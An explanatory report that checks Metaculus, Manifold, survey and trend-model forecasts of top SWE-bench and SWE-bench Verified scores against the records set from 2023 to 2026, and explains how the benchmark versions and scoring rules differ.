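# Metaculus forecasts of the top SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified scores, 2024–2025

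## What is a SWE-bench score, and how fast did the record rise?

SWE-bench tests how well AI systems can fix real software. It consists of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. People reported each problem on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss code, and somebody later fixed it. A system's score is the percentage of these problems it fixes. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago published the test in October 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI released a screened subset of 500 problems called SWE-bench Verified, and scores on it became a standard part of new model announcements.

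In 2024 and 2025, small groups of forecasters predicted the top SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified scores on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Some questions were about how high the best score would be on a given date, and others were about when it would first reach a given level. The results are now known, so we can check whether the forecasters underestimated or overestimated AI progress. That comparison depends on what a score measures.

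### How a system earns a point

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a sound task, taken from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code tried to read a variable before giving it a value. The system under test gets the text of that report (the "issue") and a complete copy of SymPy's code (the "repository") from before the fix. It has to find and rewrite the faulty lines, then submit the changes as a patch, a file that lists the lines to delete and add.

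The original fix came with a test, hidden from the system, that runs `kernS` on the same input and checks that the answer equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The test fails on the old code and passes on correctly repaired code, so OpenAI labels it FAIL_TO_PASS. Each task also has PASS_TO_PASS tests, which passed before the repair and check that it hasn't broken other parts of the program. Grading software applies the patch, runs both sets of tests, and counts the task as solved only if every test passes.

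SWE-bench gives no credit for a nearly complete fix. Cognition, the start-up that makes the coding agent Devin, describes an example in its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). The task was to add an option to all the dataset loaders in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Devin added it to several loaders but missed two, so the tests failed and the task counted as unsolved.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests, the packages of changes that programmers submit to a project. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests and discarded any pull request in which no test went from failing to passing. The 2,294 remaining tasks have, on average, a 195-word issue, a repository of 438,000 lines of code and a human fix that touched about 33 lines, so much of the work is finding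 where to make the change.

In the first experiments, in 2023, a keyword search picked out some files, and the model had to write its patch from those. Claude 2, from the AI company Anthropic, did best, at 1.96%. When the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it reached 4.8%. Cognition and the official leaderboard of the time called the easier condition "assisted" and the harder one "unassisted".

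Agents such as Devin do not fit either condition neatly. Nobody tells them which files to edit, but they can search the repository, run the code, read the error messages and try again. Cognition let Devin work for up to 45 minutes on each task. The software that gives a model these abilities is called its scaffold, and an agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one.

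### Why scores on different versions do not compare

A perfect score on the full benchmark was probably never achievable. For example, the issue in one scikit-learn task describes a function that ignores one of its settings. A fix passes the hidden test only if the function issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the original developers chose in a discussion the system cannot read.

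OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to find such cases in a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and a serious complaint from any one of them was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct fix. After further checks, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample, which left about 540 tasks. It chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from these, keeping as many of the time-consuming ones as it could and drawing the rest at random.

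Using a scaffold named Agentless, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 16% of the full benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Part of the increase came from the Verified tasks being easier on average. The annotators estimated that an experienced engineer could finish 77.8% of the original tasks in under an hour, compared with more than 90% of the Verified ones. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

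There is no fixed rate for converting a score on one version of SWE-bench into a score on another. In August 2024, the best agents scored 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on Lite, and GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified, but those three numbers were not enough to rank the systems. The word "unassisted" can also mislead, because it describes the help a system gets, not the set of tasks. An unassisted score from early 2024 is a score on the full benchmark or a sample of it, and looks low beside any score on Verified.

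### The record, from 2% to 97%

The table below lists the main steps. A "laboratory" is a company that trains its own models, and an "agent developer" builds a system around a model, often one made by another company. For 2025, Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* compiles Anthropic's announcements. Two news items, Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5* and Briefly's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5, promising an AI breakthrough*, relay the laboratories' scores from late in the year. R&D World (2026) took its figures for the Mythos models from Anthropic's system cards, the test reports published with each release. The last two rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent tester's leaderboard.

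| Date | System | Score | Tasks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 with keyword search | 1.96% | Full benchmark | Jimenez and colleagues, university researchers |
| March 2024 | Devin | 13.86% | 570 tasks from the full benchmark | Cognition, agent developer |
| August 2024 | Leading agents | 20% | Full benchmark | Official leaderboard, via OpenAI |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | 33.2% | Verified | OpenAI, laboratory |
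| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 49% | Verified | Anthropic, laboratory |
| Early December 2024 | Leading agent | about 55% | Verified | Agent developer, official leaderboard |
| Late December 2024 | Leading agent | about 62% | Verified | Agent developer, official leaderboard |
| 20 December 2024 | o3 | 71.7% | Verified | OpenAI, laboratory |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | Verified | Anthropic, laboratory, via Keenable |
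| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | Verified | Anthropic, laboratory, via Keenable |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | Verified | OpenAI, laboratory |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | Verified | Anthropic, laboratory, via Briefly |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% | Verified | OpenAI, laboratory, via Briefly |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Verified | Anthropic, laboratory, via Neowin |
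| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.42% | Verified | Anthropic, laboratory, via Keenable |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Verified | Anthropic, laboratory, via R&D World |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Verified | Anthropic, laboratory, via R&D World |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | Verified | Anthropic, laboratory |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 with mini-SWE-agent | 97.0% | Verified | Vals AI, independent tester |

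Devin made the first big jump, from 1.96% to about 13.9%. Cognition tested it on a random quarter of the benchmark, where it solved 79 of 570 tasks, so the score has a margin of error of about two and a half points either way. The result was less of an outlier than the jump suggests, since the news page on the official SWE-bench site lists another agent, SWE-agent, at 12.47% in the same month.

The top published score on SWE-bench Verified more than doubled between August and December 2024, from 33.2% to 71.7%, then rose only about nine points in the next eleven months. Much of this unevenness comes from o3, whose 71.7% OpenAI announced about four months before releasing the model. Without o3, the top score was about 62% at the end of 2024 and rose 19 points over 2025.

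The next big release after the announcement, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, scored lower. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives its score as 62.3%, or 70.2% with a custom scaffold. Brand and Denain note that some scaffolds produce several solutions to a task and then select one, which costs more and scores higher. For 2025, the table uses the laboratories' standard figures, so it omits some of these higher scores. Even the standard figures do not all cover the same tasks. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, the research group for which Brand and Denain wrote, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

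By early 2026 scores seemed to have levelled off. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, slightly below its predecessor, and the 81.42% in the table is an average over 25 runs with a modified prompt. OpenAI, which had created the Verified subset, wrote in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that progress had slowed after 74.9%. It called the test increasingly contaminated, meaning that the tasks or their solutions had appeared in models' training data, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

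Then Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, more than 12 points above any earlier score. The share of failed tasks fell by two thirds between February and April 2026, from 18.6% to 6.1%, after falling by about a third, from 28.3% to 19.1%, over the eleven months from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5.

Claude Opus 5's 97.0% at Vals AI leaves little room for improvement. It failed to solve 15 of the 500 tasks, fewer than the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had judged to be faulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese laboratory, scored 96.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%, so four tasks separated first place from third. All three models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold that scored 65% when the SWE-bench team introduced it in July 2025, in 100 lines of Python. Most of the gain since then presumably comes from the models.

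The record may well stay near 97%, because the main testers have moved on from SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI has archived the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers SWE-bench Pro and two other variants but not Verified.

### How a Metaculus forecast works

To predict a top score on Metaculus, a forecaster enters a probability distribution, a curve that spreads the chances over all possible answers. For example, a forecaster might put most of the probability on scores between 60% and 75% and a small amount on scores above 90%. The median is the value with half the probability on either side, and the lower and upper quartiles enclose the middle half. Metaculus forms the community prediction by taking a median across all forecasters, giving recent forecasts more weight so that the prediction can move as news arrives. Questions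 about when something will happen work the same way, with dates in place of scores. Forecasters earn points for accuracy rather than trading shares in an outcome, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site is not a prediction market.

Every question also has written rules for settling it, a process Metaculus calls resolution. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question, and they follow the wording of the rules wherever possible. If the outcome falls outside the scale, the question resolves as above or below the limit. If nobody can establish what happened, it resolves as ambiguous and no one receives a score. For SWE-bench, the wording determines which version of the test counts, which list of results is used, and whether a laboratory's own announcement is enough, so two questions about "the top score" in the same month can have different correct answers.

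## How close were the forecasts of the top score by a set date?

On three Metaculus questions, forecasters predicted the top score on a set date. *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) covered the full benchmark at the end of 2024. *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* covered the end of 2025 and came from the organisers of the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey. In February 2025, Harvard's AI Safety Student Team posed the same question on Metaculus to a separate group of forecasters.

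| Metaculus question | Open | Forecasters | Median | Middle half | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21921: full benchmark, unassisted, before 2025 | 24 March to 31 December 2024 | 25 | 30.9% at closing | 29.4% to 34.8% | 29.4% | +1.5 points |
| 30687: Verified, by 31 December 2025 | From December 2024 or earlier | 5 | 79.8% in December 2024 | 74.5% to 85.4% | 80.9% | −1.1 points |
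| 35035: Verified, by 31 December 2025 (Harvard) | 9 to 17 February 2025 | 10 | 94.2% at closing | 90.5% to 96.9% | 80.9% | +13.3 points |

Only the 29.4% is an official Metaculus result. After the Harvard question closed, Metaculus listed it as waiting to be resolved, and no resolution of either 2025 question has turned up. The 80.9% is Claude Opus 4.5's score from November 2025. AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers and ran the survey, used that score to settle a survey question with the same wording.

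Metaculus' *Quarterly Cup*, a tournament whose questions all resolve within three months, appears to have had no question on SWE-bench.

### The top score at the end of 2024

The 2024 question opened nine days after Cognition reported Devin's score of 13.86%. The last median forecast before the question closed was 30.9%, and the result was 29.4%. A record can't fall, so anyone who checked the leaderboard in the last week of December knew the minimum and only had to guess whether a better result would arrive within days. The closing forecast seems to have been that kind of guess, with three quarters of its probability above 29.44%.

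Two other Metaculus questions with the same opening and closing dates also had final medians close to the results. For romeodean's *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (2024), about a test of graduate-level science, the final median was 87.6 and the result was 87.7. For romeodean's *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?* (2024), about a test for general-purpose AI assistants, the final median was 65 and the result was 65.12.

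The record rose 15.5 points from Devin's score over the nine months, close to the 17.0 implied by the closing median. However, most of the gain had probably happened before the forecasters settled on that median. We would need their medians from the spring and summer of 2024 to see whether they lagged, and we have not found any. The scores that Metaculus gave the community prediction provide a little evidence about that period.

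The community prediction earned a Baseline score of 59.1 and a Peer score of 19.6. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat curve that treats every value on the question's scale as equally likely. For a numerical question the formula is

Baseline score = 100 × (ln *p* − ln *b*) / 2

where *p* is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true result and *b* is the height of the flat curve. A forecast no better than the flat curve scores 0. The average on numerical questions was 13 as of November 2023, and the best possible score is 183. Working backwards from 59.1, the community's curve was about 3.3 times as high as the flat one at 29.4%.

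Metaculus averages these scores over the whole life of a question, so the 3.3 describes a typical moment in the nine months. The closing forecast was much more precise, with a quarter of its probability between 29.44% and 30.87%, just above the result. If the scale ran from 0 to 100, the curve in that range was about 17 times as high as a flat one, and a result there would have earned about 140 points. The average of 59.1 therefore suggests that earlier forecasts were much less precise or centred on another value, but it doesn't show whether that value was too high or too low.

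The Peer score is less useful here because it only compares a forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. The average across forecasters is zero by definition, so a score of 19.6 means the combined forecast did better than individual forecasters typically did. This is normal, because a median cancels out some individual errors. Metaculus also warns that scores on single questions are not very informative.

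One earlier forecast of a similar number comes from Manifold, where people bet on future events, mostly with play money, and the prices serve as probabilities. As of September 2024, 24 traders had bet on *SOTA on a SWE-bench (Unassisted) in October 2024*, a market on the top score on 11 October. They gave a 70% chance to a score between 35% and 60%, and a 26% chance to one between 15% and 35%. By Metaculus's count, the record was still 29.4% at the end of December, so the favoured range was too high. However, the traders may have expected the market's creator to accept scores on the easier Lite version of the benchmark. The best agents had already reached 43% on that version in August, which is within the favoured range.

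### The top score at the end of 2025

The five forecasters on question 30687 came within 1.1 points of the result about a year in advance, and the result fell near the centre of the middle half of their forecasts. This would be good evidence of foresight from a larger group, but with five people, one or two different opinions could have moved the median by several points. The forecast's date is also slightly uncertain. A search index gives it as 21 December 2024, the day after OpenAI announced o3's 71.7%, but if the index is wrong, the forecast may have been made less far in advance.

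The survey had far more participants. AI Digest kept it open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). All the questions were optional, and 378 people answered the one on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, reports a median forecast of 88%, which was 7.1 points too high.

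AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of forecasters. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI found that people who expected such machines before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so a different sample might well have produced a lower median.

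Of the survey's five questions about benchmarks, only the one on SWE-bench Verified had a median forecast clearly above the result. The respondents were almost exactly right on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and on FrontierMath, a mathematics test. They were too low by about 13 points on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and by 20 points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Something about SWE-bench Verified itself probably raised the forecasts for it, since a general belief in fast progress doesn't explain why the other forecasts were accurate or too low.

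Even good forecasters guessed too high. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, came tenth of 413 on the survey's leaderboard. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Vollmer did worst relative to other respondents on SWE-bench Verified, because the forecast was too high. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third, overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, according to Cotra's own post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra answered on 13 December, a week before the o3 announcement, so excitement about o3 can't fully explain the high forecasts.

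The survey also invited people to give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 146 people gave a valid range, and 87% of the ranges included the actual score of 80.9%. So the typical respondent's forecast was too high, but their range was wide enough to include the result.

The Harvard group's ten forecasters put three quarters of their probability above 90.5%, nearly ten points higher than the eventual result. They had some reason for caution. The scale of their Metaculus question started at 64.6%, which seems to have been the top score on the official leaderboard at the time. One Manifold trader observed that the leaderboard had gained only a couple of points in the first half of January and then nothing for over 30 days.

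That trader was betting on Manifold's version of the survey question, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*. Part of the market used a currency exchangeable for real money, and Manifold shut that part down on 12 February 2025, the same week the Harvard question was open. It had 15 traders, and its final prices were 24% for a score between 75% and 85%, 29% for 85% to 90%, and 29% for anything above 90%. Spreading the probability evenly within each range gives a median of about 86%. These traders also overshot, but only by about five points.

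### Forecast gains and actual gains

A seven-point error is more serious when the top score rises by nine points in a year than when it rises by thirty. The table below therefore shows each group's forecast gain divided by the actual gain. A value of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 2 means the group expected twice the actual gain.

The comparison depends on the starting score. One column starts from o3's 71.7%, which AI Digest did not count under its rules about attempts, and the other from the top score on the official leaderboard, which was about 62.2% at the end of December 2024 and 64.6% in February 2025.

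| Forecast of the top Verified score at the end of 2025 | Median | Error | Forecast gain ÷ actual gain, from o3 | Forecast gain ÷ actual gain, from the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | 79.8% | −1.1 points | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Manifold, February 2025 | about 86% | about +5 points | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| AI Digest survey, November 2024 to January 2025 | 88% | +7.1 points | 1.8 | 1.4 |
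| Harvard group on Metaculus, February 2025 | 94.2% | +13.3 points | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The order of the groups stays the same whichever starting point we choose. The survey's earliest respondents saw a third starting figure, 55%, the record when the survey opened. From that starting point, the median respondent forecast 1.3 times the actual gain.

The biggest overestimate in these terms was for a much shorter period. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast that coding agents' score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared this with the 74.5% scored by Claude Opus 4.1, released in August. The forecast was 10.5 points too high, and the expected gain of 13 points was about five times the actual gain of 2.5. Using GPT-5's slightly higher score from that month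 would hardly change the comparison.

AI Futures Project called the progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow". The top score rose about a fifth as much as the scenario predicted. Across all the scenario's quantitative measures, the group estimated that AI had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

These overestimates are not all independent, because some of the same people were involved in several of the forecasts. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* and helped to run the AI Digest survey, whose organisers also contributed question 30687 to Metaculus. His work had also inspired the series described in Metaculus' *AI Benchmarks* (2024). The Harvard team wrote that series, which probably included the 2024 SWE-bench question. The forecasters may have overlapped too, since all of these projects drew on people with a strong interest in AI safety.

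### Forecasts made close to the deadline

By late October 2025, with two months left, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had raised the standard top score to 77.2%. The 51 traders in Manifold's play-money version of the survey question gave a 59% chance to a score between 75% and 85%, which turned out to be the correct range, and a 36% chance to a higher score. Their forecast was closer than the one in February, when traders in the cash version gave a 58% chance to scores above 85%.

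Traders in a smaller Manifold market, *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, made a different forecast at about the same time. The 17 traders put the chance of a score of 85% or more at 61%, and the expected score was 85.4%. Reaching that score would have required a rise of about eight points in two months, although the record had risen by only 5.5 points in the ten months since the o3 announcement. The record rose another 3.7 points by the end of the year.

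The median on Metaculus question 30687 also changed, and at some later date Metaculus showed an estimate of 81.8%, 0.9 points above the result. If that estimate dates from after Claude Opus 4.5's release in November, the forecasters already knew about the model's 80.9% score, and their accuracy is no more impressive than that of the closing median in 2024.

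## How close were the forecasts of when 75% and 90% would be reached?

On other Metaculus questions, forecasters predicted when a model would reach a given score. Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) opened on 16 August 2024, three days after OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified. Its author later edited the title to specify the Verified version. Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) opened on 27 September, alongside a similar question about 97.5%.

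In February 2025, only nine people had forecast when the top score would reach 75%. Their median date was 29 July 2025, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 23 February 2025 to 28 September 2026. Only thirteen people had forecast when it would reach 90%. Their median date was 21 September 2025, and the middle half ran from 28 March 2025 to 24 July 2026.

### When systems reached 75%

A published score first passed 75% on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 4 (Axios, *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reports "high compute" scores of 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 79.4% for the larger Claude Opus 4. To get these, Anthropic had the models try each task several times and discarded any patch that broke the project's visible tests. A separate scoring model then picked the best remaining patch without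 seeing the hidden tests. In the standard test, where the models had one tool for running commands and another for editing files, Sonnet 4 scored higher than Opus 4, with 72.7%.

The laboratories took four more months to reach 75% without the extra attempts. GPT-5 fell 0.1 points short in August, or about half a task out of the 477 that OpenAI used. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September (Fortune, 2025), then scored 77.2%.

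Agent developers reached 75% between those two dates. On 19 May, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, announced that its agent Trae, described in *Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified* (Gao and Tian, 2025), led the official leaderboard with 70.6%. The small company Refact.ai raised the top score to 74.4% in June, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026), a study of 133 leaderboard entries. *Trae Agent* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reported that Trae had reached 75.2% by 31 July, so the top score passed 75% in June or July.

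Trae's score also relied on several attempts, but ByteDance calls the result pass@1 because only one selected patch goes to the hidden tests. Martinez and Franch list four models used for the 75.2% score, three from Anthropic and one from Google.

The table compares these dates, and the date for 90%, with the medians.

| Threshold | Kind of score | First reached | Median forecast | Error | Inside the middle half? |
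|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Laboratory, several attempts | 22 May 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 2.2 months too late | Yes |
| 75% | Agent developer | June or July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | Between 2 months too late and 2 days too early | Yes |
| 75% | Laboratory, standard score | 29 September 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 2.0 months too early | Yes |
| 90% | Laboratory, standard score | 7 April 2026 | 21 September 2025, as of February 2025 | 6.5 months too early | Yes |
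| 90% | Laboratory, standard score | 7 April 2026 | 7 January 2026, as of September 2025 | 3.0 months too early | – |

The median forecast date for reaching 75% was within about two months of the result on any of these definitions. But some of that accuracy was probably accidental, because the forecast included outdated guesses. It put a quarter of its probability on dates up to 23 February 2025, including 7.8% on dates before 14 August 2024, which was before the question opened. Almost all of that quarter was already wrong, because no published score had reached 75% as of 22 February.

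We can roughly correct for this by removing that quarter and keeping the rest of the curve. The new median is the date that originally had 62.5% of the probability before it, which is the removed 25% plus half of the remaining 75%. That date is between July 2025 and September 2026, probably around the end of 2025. So if all nine forecasters had kept their answers up to date, their median would probably have been a few months too late.

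The edit to the question may have had the opposite effect. People who answered before the edit might have been thinking of the full benchmark, on which the best agents scored only 20% in August 2024, and so chosen later dates.

### When systems reached 90%

Anthropic announced the first score above 90% on 7 April 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card reports 93.9%, averaged over five trials. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company gave the model to selected organisations for defensive security work and did not plan a general release. If the Metaculus question counts only publicly available models, 90% was reached later and the forecasts were further off.

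The February 2025 median was six and a half months too early, but the actual date still fell in the later part of the forecast's middle half. Removing outdated guesses would have improved this forecast by moving the median later.

By September 2025 the question had 15 forecasters and the median had moved to 7 January 2026. That implied a wait of three or four months, but the actual wait was six or seven. The top standard score had risen only about three points between o3's announcement in December 2024 and GPT-5's release in August, and it had to rise about 15 more. The forecasters had noticed the slowdown but expected it to end sooner than it did.

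No system reached 90% by the end of 2025, and groups on Metaculus had disagreed widely about whether one would. In February, the people answering the 90% question put the chance between 50% and 75%, while Harvard's group on Metaculus put it above 75%. The five forecasters whose median was 79.8% put it below 25%.

The 97.5% question produced no useful forecast. Metaculus' *When will models hit 97.5% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) had one forecaster when the site annulled it on 12 November 2024. The site probably annulled it because it was set up incorrectly, as the forecast was displayed as a "49% chance", which makes sense only for a yes-or-no question. Models may still not have reached 97.5%, which would require solving 488 of the 500 tasks, three more than Claude Opus 5 solved in September 2026.

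### Why forecasts of dates are so spread out

The middle halves of these forecasts cover 19 months for the 75% question and 16 months for the 90% question. Ranges that wide are easy to hit, so it is only weak evidence of skill that the results fell inside them. They don't necessarily mean that the forecasters were unusually unsure, however. When the record rises slowly, a small uncertainty about the score becomes a large uncertainty about the date:

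uncertainty in months = uncertainty in points / points gained per month

In the eleven months after o3, the top score rose by about 0.84 points a month. At that pace, each point of uncertainty about the score adds 1.2 months of uncertainty about the date. On the question about the end of 2025, the five forecasters' middle half spanned 10.9 points, or about 13 months, which is not much narrower than the range on the 90% question.

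The formula assumes steady progress, but the record stays flat between releases and then jumps. Because GPT-5 scored 74.9%, just 0.1 points short, no laboratory's standard score reached 75% until the next big release, on 29 September. Those 0.1 points would have changed the answer to a question about the top score at the end of August by only 0.1 points.

Claude Mythos Preview raised the record from 81.4% to 93.9% in a single jump, so a question about 85% would have had the same answer as the one about 90%. To forecast the dates for 75% and 90% well, forecasters had to predict both how fast models were improving and when a laboratory would announce its next much better model.

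Dates also have more room to vary than scores. A top score can't fall below the current record or rise above 100%, but a threshold might take decades to reach, or never be reached. The scale of the 75% question ran to the end of 2060. Forecasters had a specific reason to consider very late dates for 90%. Epoch AI estimates that up to 10% of the tasks are faulty, and if the share is that high, a system would have to solve every sound task to reach 90%.

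### A trend model's forecasts

In February 2025, the same month as the Metaculus forecasts above, researchers published a statistical model that predicted both scores and dates. It estimates an Elo rating from a release date, then a benchmark score from that rating.

Elo ratings come from chess. For language models, people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a model's rating rises when it wins. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that people will prefer model A to model B:

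chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of B − Elo of A) / 400))

With a 100-point lead, A wins about 64% of the time. The first step of the trend model is to fit a straight line to the ratings of leading models by release date and extend it to estimate the best rating on a future date.

The second step converts that Elo rating into a SWE-bench Verified score, using an S-shaped curve fitted to models that have both. The curve is steepest in the middle and flattens towards 0% and 100%, so the same gain in Elo adds fewer points when the score is already high.

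The researchers chose this method after comparing six. Some predicted scores directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, either Elo or a single number summarising a model's results on many benchmarks. The researchers checked how well each method would have predicted known results for 38 language models on a public leaderboard.

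They then made two forecasts for the start of 2026, which assumed different levels of "elicitation", the effort developers put into getting the best performance out of a model. The forecast was 54% with low elicitation, meaning a general-purpose agent with a simple scaffold, and 87% with high elicitation, meaning the best agents available.

The top standard score in January 2026 was still Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%, so the model's high forecast overshot by 6.1 points. That error was about the same size as the AI Digest survey's, smaller than that of Harvard's group, and larger than that of the five forecasters who had expected 79.8%.

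The low forecast, by contrast, was an underestimate. The closest actual comparison is mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a command line. In July 2025, SWE-bench reported a score of 65% for mini-SWE-agent, already 11 points above the forecast for six months later. Even GPT-5 Mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, reached 59.9% with the same agent.

The model overestimated how much an elaborate scaffold would add. It forecast a gap of 33 points between simple agents and the best ones, but in July 2025 Trae's 75.2% was only about 10 points above mini-SWE-agent's score. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out recent gains from letting models reason longer before answering. That omission may explain why the forecast for simple agents was too low, but not why the forecast for the best agents was too high.

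The trend model came much closer than the Metaculus forecasters to the date when 90% was reached, 7 April 2026. The model predicted around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The Metaculus forecasters predicted 21 September 2025, just before the start of that interval.

This success was partly due to the timing of one announcement. In early 2026 the record was nearly nine points below 90%, and it stayed there until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had waited until July, the model's forecast would have been about four months too early instead of one.

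## Why did several forecasts overshoot, and how much depends on what counts as a score?

Epoch AI read the written explanations that a few dozen respondents to the AI Digest survey gave for their forecasts, and found three main arguments for high scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents thought these coding tasks were especially well suited to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some expected laboratories to tune their models for this test, since Anthropic often listed it first in its announcements and some laboratory staff were assigned to raise the score. Others argued that benchmark scores follow an S-curve. With the record at 72%, they thought the steep part had begun and expected a fast climb to about 90%.

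### How the forecasters' reasons held up

Reasoning models brought a large gain, but much of it came before 2025. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1, its previous reasoning model. That is about two and a half times the record's gain in the eleven months after the o3 announcement. Respondents who answered after the announcement may have counted the same improvement twice, once in the starting score and again in the gain they expected.

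The laboratories also kept competing on the benchmark, raising the standard record six times between May and November 2025, but by only 0.4 to 3 points each time. Progress might have been even slower without that effort, so the argument may still have been right, but forecasters could not tell from it how large the gains would be.

The S-curve argument was weaker than it looked. On the simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, the speed of progress depends on the current score:

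gain per month = *k* × *s* × (1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the share of tasks solved and *k* is a constant. Progress is fastest at 50%. It slows to about 81% of its top speed by 71.7% and to about 42% by 88%. Someone who started from the older record of 55% could reasonably expect a year on the steep part of the curve, but o3's score was already past the steepest point. The record didn't follow the curve. It rose slowly through 2025, then jumped to 93.9% where the curve should have been flattening.

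Epoch AI's analyst thought all three arguments were broadly right and was slightly puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. The analyst suggested that models still fell short on some problems, or that the miss was just chance, and advised against reading much into it. The record jumped past the survey's median little more than three months after the deadline, which gives some support to that view.

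### Where the forecasts started from

The survey's earliest respondents saw a record of 55%, held by Amazon's Q Developer Agent. According to AI Futures Project, 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard forecast before the o3 announcement and 275 after it. Epoch AI found that some people who expected slower progress had reasoned from the 55% figure. Starting from that outdated figure probably lowered the median forecast, so it can't explain why the median was too high.

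In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues announced that they would not count o3's 71.7%. They described it as a "PASS@5" score, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempted patches passes the hidden tests. They objected that a human programmer can't use the hidden tests to find out which patch works.

OpenAI's documents suggest that this was a misreading. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* says each model had "5 tries to generate a candidate patch", which sounds like the best of five. But OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* (2025) uses the same words and explains the calculation. The model makes five attempts at each task, OpenAI discards any empty patches, and the task's score is the share of the remaining patches that pass. If all five are empty, the task counts as failed.

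If a model produces two empty patches and three non-empty ones, one of which passes, OpenAI's method gives it a third of a point. Scoring the best of five would give it a full point, and counting the empty patches as failures would give it a fifth. So OpenAI's method scores a little high, but its result is much closer to a single-attempt score than to a best-of-five score.

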